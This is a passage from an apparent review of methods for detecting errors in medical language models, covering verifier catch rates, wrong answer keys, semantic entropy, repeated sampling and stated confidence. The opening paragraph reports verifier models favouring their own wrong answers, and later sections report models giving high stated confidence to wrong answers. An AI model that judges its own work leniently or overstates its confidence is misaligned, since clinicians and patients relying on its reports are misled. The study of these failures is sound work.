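A verifier with a low catch rate may be lenient with every model's answers, or it may miss its own errors more often than those of other models. To tell these apart, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, every verifier favoured its own errors. A model might favour everything it wrote, so the comparison also needs right answers. When the researchers added them, the models' preference for their own answers was on average about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

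### Answer keys that are wrong

As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from faulty questions. Suppose a model's answers differ from the answer key on 25 of 500 questions, and on 10 of those the key is wrong and the model is right. A perfect verifier would reject the 15 real errors and accept the other 10 answers, so its measured catch rate would be 15 of 25, or 60%.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training exams. Its answer differed from the answer key only once, on a question about preventing hip fractures. The key for that question dates from 2011–2012 and may no longer reflect current practice, and four other models also disagreed with it. So GPT-6 Sol may already be making no errors on these questions for a verifier to catch.

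Some answer keys are plainly wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes one that assigns chewing to the ninth cranial nerve instead of the fifth. Some questions can't be answered. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that refers to a summary the dataset doesn't contain. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping unanswerable questions and changing the key to "not available", so that declining to answer would count as correct.

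Estimates of how common these faults are depend on who checks the answers. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), the only reviewer was the benchmark's designer, an emergency physician, who rated 44% of 241 reference answers fully correct and 29.5% wrong. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions chosen because GPT-4 had missed most of them. Each clinician agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time, but it is unclear how often the key was wrong. A study of error detection selects questions in much the same way when it collects those a model got "wrong", so faulty keys will affect a larger share of those questions than of the whole exam.

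Clinicians should recheck every answer marked wrong and a sample of those marked right, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a workable procedure in which raters answered each MedQA question, then saw the key and said whether they would change their answer. They could also choose several options or report missing information, which separates a wrong key from an ambiguous or unanswerable question.

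Automatic grading also needs checking. Cacioli (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that a scoring program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it did not detect right answers inside longer sentences. After the grading was corrected, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative of the four dropped to third.

### Questions seen in training

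A model trained on an exam question and its answer key can reject any other answer from memory, without medical reasoning. This would inflate the share of errors it detects, especially when it judges another model's answers. It would mostly answer memorised questions correctly itself, so its remaining errors may not resemble the ones it makes on new patients.

Madrid-García and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test material in training, because the exam questions are public and 60 of the 70 diagnostic cases in their other test are published case reports. They compared accuracy on 30 questions from the three latest exams with accuracy on the older ones. The difference was no more than 4 percentage points for three of the models, which is mildly reassuring, but the newer questions were public too. Results on unpublished cases, or on cases that arose after a model's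 training ended, would be much stronger evidence.

### How many errors a test needs

A model that gets 95% of 500 questions right makes 25 errors. If a verifier catches 15 of them, its catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be far from that. The Wilson formula, a standard way to find a 95% interval for a proportion, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\approx 0.41\ \text{to}\ 0.77$$

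with $\hat p=0.6$, $n=25$ and $z=1.96$. The verifier may miss most of the errors or catch three-quarters of them. A competing method that caught 18 of the 25 would look better, at 72%, but the difference could easily be chance.

The sample size for the catch rate is the number of errors, not the number of questions. The false rejection rate is much more precise because it is based on 475 right answers. If the verifier rejects 24 of them, or 5%, the interval runs from about 3% to 7%. To narrow the catch rate's interval to about 5 points either side, a test would need roughly 370 errors, or 7,400 questions at 95% accuracy. Asking the same 500 questions ten times would produce about 250 wrong answers, but they would come from largely the same questions, so they could not count as 250 separate errors.

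Confident errors, which readers are most likely to believe, are even rarer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used 1,273 questions. GPT-6 Luna, one of its most accurate models, gave 979 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and only 26 of them were wrong. Another model, Jev, gave 877 answers a probability that high, and 15 were wrong. Harder questions produce more errors per question, but those errors may differ in kind from the ones made in routine care.

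### Weighting errors by clinical harm

A catch rate counts all errors equally, though missing a wrong follow-up interval is usually less serious than missing a fatal drug dose. Jin and colleagues point out that false acceptance and false rejection may not be equally serious either, since the first endorses a wrong medical answer and the second withholds a right one. They treat false acceptance as the more important measure, but they don't weight individual errors by severity.

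One way to do that is to have clinicians give each error a harm score $h_i$ before anyone runs the verifier:

$$\text{harm-weighted catch rate}=\frac{\sum_{\text{caught errors}}h_i}{\sum_{\text{all errors}}h_i}$$

Suppose 23 of the 25 errors have a severity score of 1 and the other two, which could be fatal, have a score of 20. The total is 63. A verifier that catches 15 minor errors has a raw catch rate of 60% and a weighted rate of 24%. Another verifier that catches five minor errors and both dangerous ones has a raw rate of 28% and a weighted rate of 71%. The scores are a matter of judgment, so a study should also give the unweighted rates and list the severe errors that the verifier missed.

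### Comparing models of different accuracy

Psychologists call answering a question the type-1 task and judging one's own answer the type-2 task. Type-2 sensitivity, their term for discrimination in the second task, is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from bias, the general tendency to feel sure.

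They also explain that measured sensitivity rises when the task gets easier, even if the person's self-judgment has not improved. If someone guesses between two options on every question, half of the answers are right by luck, and no confidence rating could distinguish them from the wrong ones. The effect can be large for an observer who chooses between two options on noisy evidence and rates confidence perfectly from the same evidence. If the noise is normally distributed, this observer has an AUROC of about 0.66 when 69% of the answers are right and about 0.80 when 84% are right.

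This complicates comparisons between medical models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.582 for a model with 56.4% accuracy and 0.819 for one with 84.9%. The two-option calculation doesn't apply exactly to exam questions with more options, but the difference in accuracy alone could explain much of the gap in AUROC.

Fleming and Lau favour a measure that allows for accuracy. In a two-option task, $d'$ expresses how well a person tells the options apart, in units of noise. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The ratio of the two is called metacognitive efficiency:

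$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers is lost when the person rates confidence.

Cacioli argues that this ratio doesn't suit open questions, because they lack the two-option choice needed to calculate $d'$. He instead measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence score removes. Among four small models answering trivia questions, this share was 15% for the most accurate model and 30% for the least accurate, so a more accurate model's confidence scores aren't necessarily more informative about its errors.

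A hospital choosing between two systems should count the errors each would let through, whatever the reason. A researcher who wants to know which model is better at detecting its own errors should compare the models on sets of questions where their accuracy is similar.

### Two models scored

In the rheumatology study by Madrid-García and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna ran in a mode that returns a probability for each option instead of text. It gave the same answer to each of 52 diagnostic cases in all three runs, and 19 of those answers were wrong. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer on six cases. The two models' AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.876 and 0.872, despite this difference in self-agreement.

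Two hypothetical models each answer 10,000 unpublished questions whose answer keys clinicians have checked. Each gets 9,500 right and then rejects 1,000 of its own answers. Because the models have the same accuracy and reject the same number of answers, neither factor can explain a difference in how many of their errors they catch.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same answer in five runs | 98% | 70% |
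| Own errors caught, out of 500 | 75 (15%) | 350 (70%) |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 12% to 18% | 66% to 74% |
| Right answers rejected, out of 9,500 | 925 (9.7%) | 650 (6.8%) |
| Errors caught by a question-only baseline that also rejects 1,000 | 75 | 75 |
| AUROC for answers to the same question | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Reproducible errors caught | 45 of 450 | 110 of 200 |
| Arbitrary errors caught | 30 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
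| Other models' errors caught | 60% | 72% |
| Severe errors caught | 4 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Model A catches more than the 50 errors that random rejection would catch, but no more than the question-only baseline does. It also barely separates right from wrong answers to the same question, so it is probably flagging hard questions. It catches 60% of other models' errors, so general leniency can't explain why it catches so few of its own. Model B gives varying answers to 30% of the questions and still misses almost half of its reproducible errors.

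Each model accepts 9,000 answers, of which 425 are wrong for Model A (about one in 21) and 150 are wrong for Model B (one in 60). A user who tested the models only by repeating questions would still choose Model A.

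## Studies that ask the same question many times

Asking a question several times is the easiest way to look for a model's errors. If the answers disagree, a hospital can treat them as doubtful. The method doesn't need reference answers, a second model or access to the model's internal activity, so hospitals can use it on commercial systems that return only text. In medical studies from 2026, its AUROC ranges from 0.56, barely above chance, to 0.79. It works only when wrong answers vary more than right ones, and the size of that difference depends on the task and the model.

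### How semantic entropy works

When a model picks option letters, researchers can count how often its choice changes. Free text is harder to compare because a model rarely writes the same sentences twice. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, five small models answered 100 consumer health questions ten times each, at a low temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and dataset, 76% to 99% of the outputs were unique as text, but outputs for the same question had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. Even dissimilar texts get fairly high scores on this kind of measure, but most of the variation still seems to have been in the wording.

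Semantic entropy therefore counts meanings instead of wordings. Suppose a doctor describes a 70-year-old woman who became breathless a week after a hip replacement and asks a model for the most likely diagnosis. The model answers ten times at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.

A program then compares the answers in pairs. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever it is true, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. "Pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in an artery of the lung" belong together, while "pneumonia" starts a new group. Say that six answers mean pulmonary embolism, three mean pneumonia and one means heart failure. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$:

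$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_{10}p_i=0.133+0.157+0.100=0.39$$

With ten answers and this logarithm, the score runs from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to 1, when they all differ in meaning. Nine matching answers and one exception score 0.14, and an even split between two diagnoses scores 0.301. A hospital that withheld every answer scoring above 0.3 would withhold the evenly split one, even though pulmonary embolism may well be right.

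The grouping step can also separate answers that differ only in detail. If one of the three pneumonia answers specified the right lower lobe, the program would put it in its own group, because plain "pneumonia" doesn't entail it. The entropy would then rise to 0.47.

The calculation above uses only counts. Farquhar and colleagues describe another version that weights each group by the probability the model gave to its answers. The two versions performed about equally well, and the one based on counts can be used with the many commercial systems that don't reveal those probabilities. For longer texts, the researchers split the text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A hospital could in principle check a discharge letter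 in the same way.

All ten answers in the example share a semantic entropy score of 0.39, so the score can flag a question that the model answers inconsistently but can't identify which of the answers is wrong.

### Results on general-knowledge questions

Farquhar and colleagues published their results in 2024, using models that are now several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and mathematical word problems. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact words averaged 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.10. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity averaged 0.687.

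Farquhar and colleagues took this last comparison as a sign that a large share of the models' mistakes were arbitrary. Semantic entropy did better than the classifier even though it can spot only arbitrary errors, while the classifier could in principle learn to spot any kind. The inference is plausible for those models, but the classifier may have been weak.

A year later, Tan and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately on science and trivia questions. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that only arbitrary errors became rarer as models grew. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

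On the reproducible errors, semantic entropy's AUROC was as low as 0.36, which is worse than guessing (0.5). This can happen because a reproducible error has an entropy of about zero by definition, while some right answers vary a little. If 80% of right answers agree completely and 20% don't, a reproducible error ties with the 80% and looks more trustworthy than the 20%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40.

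Much of that result follows from the definition, so the other methods that Tan and colleagues tested are more informative. In one, they asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the score, which doesn't depend on sampling. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on arbitrary errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on reproducible ones. Reproducible errors are harder to detect in general, although adding signals from a second model helped.

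A study that pools both kinds of error gets a weighted average of the two results. If $s$ is the share of errors that are reproducible,

$$\text{AUROC}=s\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{reproducible}}+(1-s)\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{arbitrary}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.46 for reproducible errors and 0.88 for other errors. If 20% of the errors were reproducible, the pooled AUROC would be 0.80, close to the 2024 average. At 50% it would be 0.67, and at 80% it would be 0.55. The same method can therefore look useful on one model and nearly worthless on another, even if its AUROC for each kind of error is the same on both.

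The strongest current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some evidence suggests that this makes their errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Both modes use the same learned parameters, so reasoning is the only difference. Each model answered 1,171 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, eight times in each mode.

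Althoubi then measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer three times and another twice, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons. On one set of ten-option questions, it rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for the smaller model. Reasoning also removes many easy errors, and this alone could make the remaining errors more repetitive. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the model had got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

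Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models got right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. A user would see fewer errors but would be less likely to notice each one by asking again. Althoubi didn't include a medical dataset, so a hospital would need to check whether its own model behaves the same way.

### Medical questions with ten answers each

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough medical test, reported in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They publicly registered their plan before running the study, which limits the freedom to pick the analysis with the best result. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on five datasets.

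The researchers also tested whether better prompting could prevent errors. They compared 12 techniques, from answering directly to checking the answer in several passes. Of 176 comparisons with a baseline, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

Majority voting discards the disagreement between the ten answers. Eryılmaz and colleagues tested how well that disagreement, measured as entropy, separated right answers from wrong ones. They had the models answer each question ten times without worked examples in the prompt. They also withheld the half of the answers with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest.

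| Dataset | Task | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gain from withholding half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, based on a research abstract | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where a patient goes after the emergency department | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

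All four gains were larger than those from withholding the same number of answers at random, but their practical value differs a lot. If a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, withholding 500 answers at random would leave about 150 of the 300 errors. With a gain of 10.2 points, as on LongHealth, 99 errors would remain. With the gain of 4.3 points on the emergency data, about 129 would remain, so the hospital would lose half of the model's answers to remove 21 more errors than random withholding would.

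Comparison with a random baseline also doesn't show whether entropy detects wrong answers or mostly identifies hard questions. A baseline that uses only the question would help distinguish the two.

#### Why the method nearly fails on emergency disposition

Disposition is the decision about where a patient goes at the end of an emergency visit, usually home or to a hospital ward. On this task, the models' self-agreement was 0.83 when they were right and 0.79 when they were wrong. On LongHealth, the figures were 0.94 and 0.77. Entropy relies on differences in agreement to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the difference was only 0.04 on the emergency data, compared with 0.17 on LongHealth.

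Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the difference to how arbitrary the errors were. But the models' wrong answers were about equally stable on the two datasets, at 0.77 and 0.79. The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed mainly because the stability of right answers fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The comparison is rough, since a task with fewer possible answers produces more agreement by chance, but it suggests that unstable right answers contribute to the problem, along with reproducible errors.

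The task probably accounts for both. A question about a patient record usually has its answer somewhere in the text. A model that finds the passage will tend to give the same answer each time, and one that misses it may give different answers. Whether an emergency patient goes home also depends on later test results, free beds, who can look after the patient and how cautious the doctor is, and the model may have little of this information. If it tends to predict admission for older patients with chest pain, it will make the same mistake every time it is asked about one who went home. For a borderline patient, it may give different answers and still match the doctor's decision.

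Asking the model again doesn't give it the missing information. The reference answer also records only what one department decided, and a different doctor might have sent the same patient elsewhere. The model may repeat some of these "errors" because they are reasonable judgments.

Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using disagreement "as a triage filter, never as a certificate of correctness", and their figures support both parts of this advice. *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025), which covers ten open models, eleven medical specialties and six types of question, reports that the performance of uncertainty scores varied substantially by specialty and question type. The filter would therefore need separate testing for each use, since a threshold that works for cardiology questions may not work for psychiatry.

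### Medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) applied the counting version of the method to radiology. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, answered 706 questions about images. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, then judged which of its own answers meant the same thing. The researchers took one more answer at a low temperature as the model's official answer, and withheld it if the entropy of the 15 samples was above 0.3, about a quarter of the maximum.

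Accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 51.7% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 54.8% to 68.3% for GPT-4.1. (The paper prints 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its results for the two datasets give 68.3%.) With the same threshold, the filter let through 79 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers (23%) and 158 of GPT-4.1's 319 (50%). It also withheld 110 of GPT-4o's right answers and 46 of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's answers varied less at the same temperature, so fewer of them exceeded the threshold. Wienholt and colleagues advise setting the threshold separately for each model.

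Much of the improvement came from dropping one difficult type of question. In the larger dataset, a quarter of the questions asked the model to name an abnormality, and GPT-4o got 13.6% of these right. The other questions asked about the type of scan, the plane or the organ shown, and accuracy on these ranged from 70% to 82%. The filter kept 11 of the 125 abnormality questions and most of the other questions.

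If the filter had kept the same number of questions of each type but chosen them at random, GPT-4o's accuracy on this dataset would still have risen from 59.0% to about 72.6%. With the actual filter, it rose to 79.0%. So about 14 of the 20 points came from the change in the mix of questions, which a hospital could have made by not asking the model about abnormalities. The other 6 or so came from picking out better answers within each type.

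For GPT-4.1, the filter didn't help on those questions. It kept 31 of the 125, and the model got 3 right (9.7%), compared with 12.8% before filtering. On the other 28, the model gave wrong answers that varied little. Finding abnormalities is the main reason for most scans, so these are the errors a radiologist would most want to catch.

The method is also fairly expensive. Fifteen answers require 210 entailment checks, because the program tests each pair in both directions. Wienholt and colleagues put the total at about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 for the checks. Multiple-choice questions avoid the cost of these checks, since a program can compare the chosen letters.

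*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each model answered every case 20 times, and its score for the case was the share of answers that matched the majority. The score's AUROC was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5, 0.67 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 for GPT-4o. Combining agreement with the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC slightly for all four.

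Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o agreed with themselves to almost the same degree, both scoring close to 0.8 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. But self-agreement predicted Gemini's errors fairly well and GPT-4o's poorly. Part of this gap may come from accuracy, since Gemini got 72% of the cases right by majority vote and GPT-4o got 47%, and higher accuracy alone can raise AUROC. The estimates are also imprecise. Gemini's majority answer was wrong on only 26 cases, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.68 to 0.90.

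### Rewording the question and drawing more samples

Repeating a question is useful only if the settings let the answers vary. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, Workum, Volkers and colleagues (2025) gave five models 100 intensive-care exam questions ten times each at a temperature of zero. They called an answer consistent if it appeared in at least eight of the ten runs. Mistral Large was consistent on all 100 questions and wrong on 19, so a filter that rejected inconsistent answers would have caught none of its errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo was consistent on 74 questions and wrong on 24 of those.

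Rewording a question can vary a model's answers even at a temperature of zero, but it often fails to change a wrong answer. In Hariprasad's study, Gemma 2 repeated its errors on reworded licensing questions, and the same pattern held on the other two question sets. Of the four models trained to follow instructions, Gemma 2 had the lowest accuracy on all three sets, between 33% and 43.5%, and the highest average agreement, between 0.85 and 0.89.

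Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have inherited fixed biases from the larger model it was trained to imitate, such as a bias toward certain positions in the list of options. The study didn't test this, but shuffling the options would be a simple test. If the bias depends on position, the answer should change when the options move, which would make a seemingly reproducible error detectable.

Rewording can also create disagreement that has little to do with the medical question. In Hariprasad's tests, Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on licensing questions fell from 48% with only the question and options to 26.5% when it was told to respond as a practising physician. Some of its changed answers came from that instruction, but with a filter they would have counted as doubt about the diagnosis. The models also had to reply within ten tokens, which is too few for reasoning, and they are much weaker than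 those now in use. A larger model might be less sensitive to wording, but rewording would then also reveal less.

Drawing more samples helps catch errors that a model makes often but not always. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, ten independent samples will all give that answer about 35% of the time, and 50 samples will do so only about 0.5% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, 50 samples will still all agree 95% of the time. More samples also turn up more stray variations among right answers, so a rule that requires full agreement would withhold more right answers too.

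These persistent errors limit how reliable the accepted answers can become. Requiring every sample to agree is the strictest agreement rule possible, and it would still leave 13% of the accepted answers wrong on the licensing questions that Wang and colleagues used. A hospital would need a signal other than agreement to lower that figure much further.

### Verification that measures agreement

Some methods described as verification also score a model's agreement with itself, although their names suggest a check against the facts.

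Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) introduced Two-Phase Verification in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*. The model answers a medical question, explains its answer step by step, and then writes a question to test the claim in each step. One example is the claim that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload. The model turns this into a question about which condition these cells usually indicate.

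The model answers each of these questions twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with the original statement in front of it. A separate language program checks whether the two answers entail each other, much as in semantic entropy. The uncertainty score is the share of statements whose two answers don't match:

$$\text{uncertainty}=\frac{\text{inconsistent statements}}{\text{all statements in the explanation}}$$

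An explanation with five statements and two mismatches scores 0.4.

This procedure uses no information from outside the model. If the model learned something false about sideroblasts in training, it will probably give the same false statement both times, and the statement will pass. The method also tests each claim in an explanation without testing whether the claims lead to the answer. In the hospital pneumonia case described earlier, a model could correctly state both times that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The method would not detect the mistake of applying that fact to a patient who had been in hospital for a week.

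Two-Phase Verification was the best of seven methods, but the results were modest. Its AUROC averaged 0.586 across three medical question sets and two sizes of Llama 2, compared with 0.533 for semantic entropy, and its highest single result was 0.646. The models were also very weak by current standards. The smaller one got only 30% of its licensing questions right, so there was little knowledge for any of these methods to use.

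Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, built a larger system, called MARC, around the same idea. Four copies of a small Qwen model receive instructions to act as a lung, heart, nerve or digestive specialist. Each one answers the question, states its confidence $C$ and goes through a version of Two-Phase Verification with four test questions. If $I$ is the share of those questions on which its two answers disagree, its score is

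$$S=C\,(1-I)$$

A specialist that states 90% confidence and contradicts itself on one question out of four gets a score of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The system then weights each specialist's answer by its score and chooses the answer with the most support.

MARC compares the two answers by the words they share, which is cruder than an entailment check. "Warfarin is safe in pregnancy" and "warfarin is not safe in pregnancy" share nearly all their words, so they would count as consistent.

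On 250 licensing questions, adding this check to a single specialist halved its calibration error, from 0.355 to 0.178, but its AUROC fell from 0.574 to 0.556. Without the check, the specialist's average stated confidence was 90%, while 54% of its answers were right. The check cut average confidence to 42%, which was closer to the true accuracy, but the confidence scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The check alone lowered AUROC on three of Martinez's four test sets.

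The full system of four specialists did better, with a calibration error of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.630. Its AUROC was 0.056 higher than a single specialist's, a difference small enough on 250 questions that it could be due to chance. The system also needs about 16 times as many calls to the model.

Martinez mostly chose questions on which the four specialists initially disagreed, because doubtful cases matter most for a measure of uncertainty. This leaves out many questions on which all four made the same mistake, which are the hardest test for a method that relies on consistency. Martinez acknowledges that a specialist that consistently gives the same wrong answer still gets a high score, and proposes checking its claims against clinical guidelines or published research instead of its own earlier statements.

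## Studies that ask the model how confident it is

In most medical studies so far, asking a model for a confidence number has caught few of its errors. Models give high numbers to almost all their answers, so wrong answers score nearly as high as right ones. The probability that a model assigns to its chosen option usually separates the two better, but a chat window doesn't normally show it. Asking for a number might still catch errors that repetition misses, because a model that repeats a wrong diagnosis in every run could give its confidence as only 60%. It also takes one extra line of text instead of ten extra answers.

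### Stated confidence and token probability

Researchers ask models for their confidence in several ways. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) told each model to reply with only an option letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) first had the model explain and give its answer, then showed it the question and answer in a second prompt and asked for a score. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) had models divide 100% among the four answer options.

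The model writes its stated confidence as ordinary text, token by token, like the rest of its reply. The token probability comes from the step in which the model picks its answer. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.10, B 0.62, C 0.25 and D 0.03. A greedy decoder picks B, so the token probability of the answer is 0.62. When the model then writes its confidence, nothing in the procedure makes it report 62%, and the most probable number may be 95. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people express confidence, since the stated numbers come in multiples of five and rarely fall below 80.

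Token probability is closely related to self-agreement. If a model gives answer B a token probability of 0.62, it would choose B in about 62 of 100 runs when answering directly at a temperature of 1. One run therefore provides the probability that repeated sampling can only estimate. Like self-agreement, token probability is poor at detecting errors that the model repeats from run to run.

### High numbers on wrong answers

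Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, gave four AI systems 237 questions from China's 2024 nurse licensing exam. Each system explained every option, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted 8 or more as high confidence.

| System | Wrong answers with high confidence | Right answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 76 of 86 (88%) | 146 of 151 (97%) |
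| GPT-4o | 67 of 71 (94%) | 165 of 166 (99%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 30 of 32 (94%) | 204 of 205 (99.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33 of 35 (94%) | 199 of 202 (98.5%) |

The left-hand column means little without the right-hand one, because a system that scored every answer at 9 would also have high confidence on all its errors. Together, the four systems gave low scores to 28 answers, 18 of which were wrong. A low score was therefore a fairly good warning of an error, but only 18 of the 224 errors (8%) received one.

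DeepSeek V3's confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, and Xu and colleagues single it out for praise for this reason. But a user would want the model to be less confident when it is wrong, and with only 35 errors the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Omar and colleagues compared average confidence on right and wrong answers. They took 655 licensing questions from five specialties, had GPT-4 reword each one twice, and gave all 1,965 versions to twelve models. The models' confidence in their chosen option averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest gap in the paper's table is 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, and four of the twelve models were slightly more confident when wrong.

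A gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers is less useful when the scores vary widely. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, with standard deviations of about 16 and 14 points. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.60. With standard deviations of 2 points, the same gap would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

The way researchers ask for confidence also seems to affect how high it is. GPT-4o appeared underconfident when it had to divide 100% among four options, averaging 63% confidence with 74% accuracy. All nine models in Bentegeac and colleagues' study, including GPT-4o, typically gave more than 80% when asked for a single number. The comparison is rough because the questions also differed, but a finding that GPT-4o is overconfident may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

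Free-text answers show the same pattern. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched an expert panel's on 90.5% of a sample. About 88% of the clinically serious errors came with a confidence score of 8 or more. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of the high-confidence answers were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers, so a high score did not help readers identify adequate answers.

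Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better than the overall result suggests. By the paper's figures, about 3% of its answers scored below 8, but 10 of its 26 serious errors did. With so few errors, this is only weak evidence that low scores can help identify the most dangerous answers.

### How much better token probabilities do

Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence on the same answers. Nine models answered 2,522 US licensing questions at a temperature of zero, and the researchers recorded both the stated number and the probability of the chosen letter. The models date from 2024 or earlier. These are the results for six of them:

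| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |

AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, which may explain part of the difference between rows but can't explain the difference between columns, because the two scores in each row apply to the same answers.

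Stated confidence does badly partly because it takes so few values. If a score had only two levels, its AUROC would be

$$\text{AUROC}=0.5+\frac{r-w}{2}$$

where $r$ is the share of right answers at the high level and $w$ is the share of wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 95% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones were above the best cut-off, which gives 0.52. For GPT-4o the shares were 66% and 26%, which gives 0.70. Both results match the AUROC for the full scale, so a scale with 101 possible values carried about as much information as a yes-or-no flag.

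GPT-4o got about 2,245 questions right and 277 wrong. Withholding every answer below the best cut-off for stated confidence would catch about 205 of the errors but also withhold 763 right answers. Using the best cut-off for token probability instead would catch about 241 errors and withhold 471 right answers. These figures slightly overstate how well the cut-offs work, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same questions.

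The token probabilities were also too high. For GPT-4o and three other models, the best cut-off for separating right answers from wrong ones rounds to 100%, so a clinician who saw "97%" would have had reason to doubt the answer. The advantage shrank for small models working in languages other than English. On licensing questions from mainland China, token probability had an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

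#### When the answer is longer than one letter

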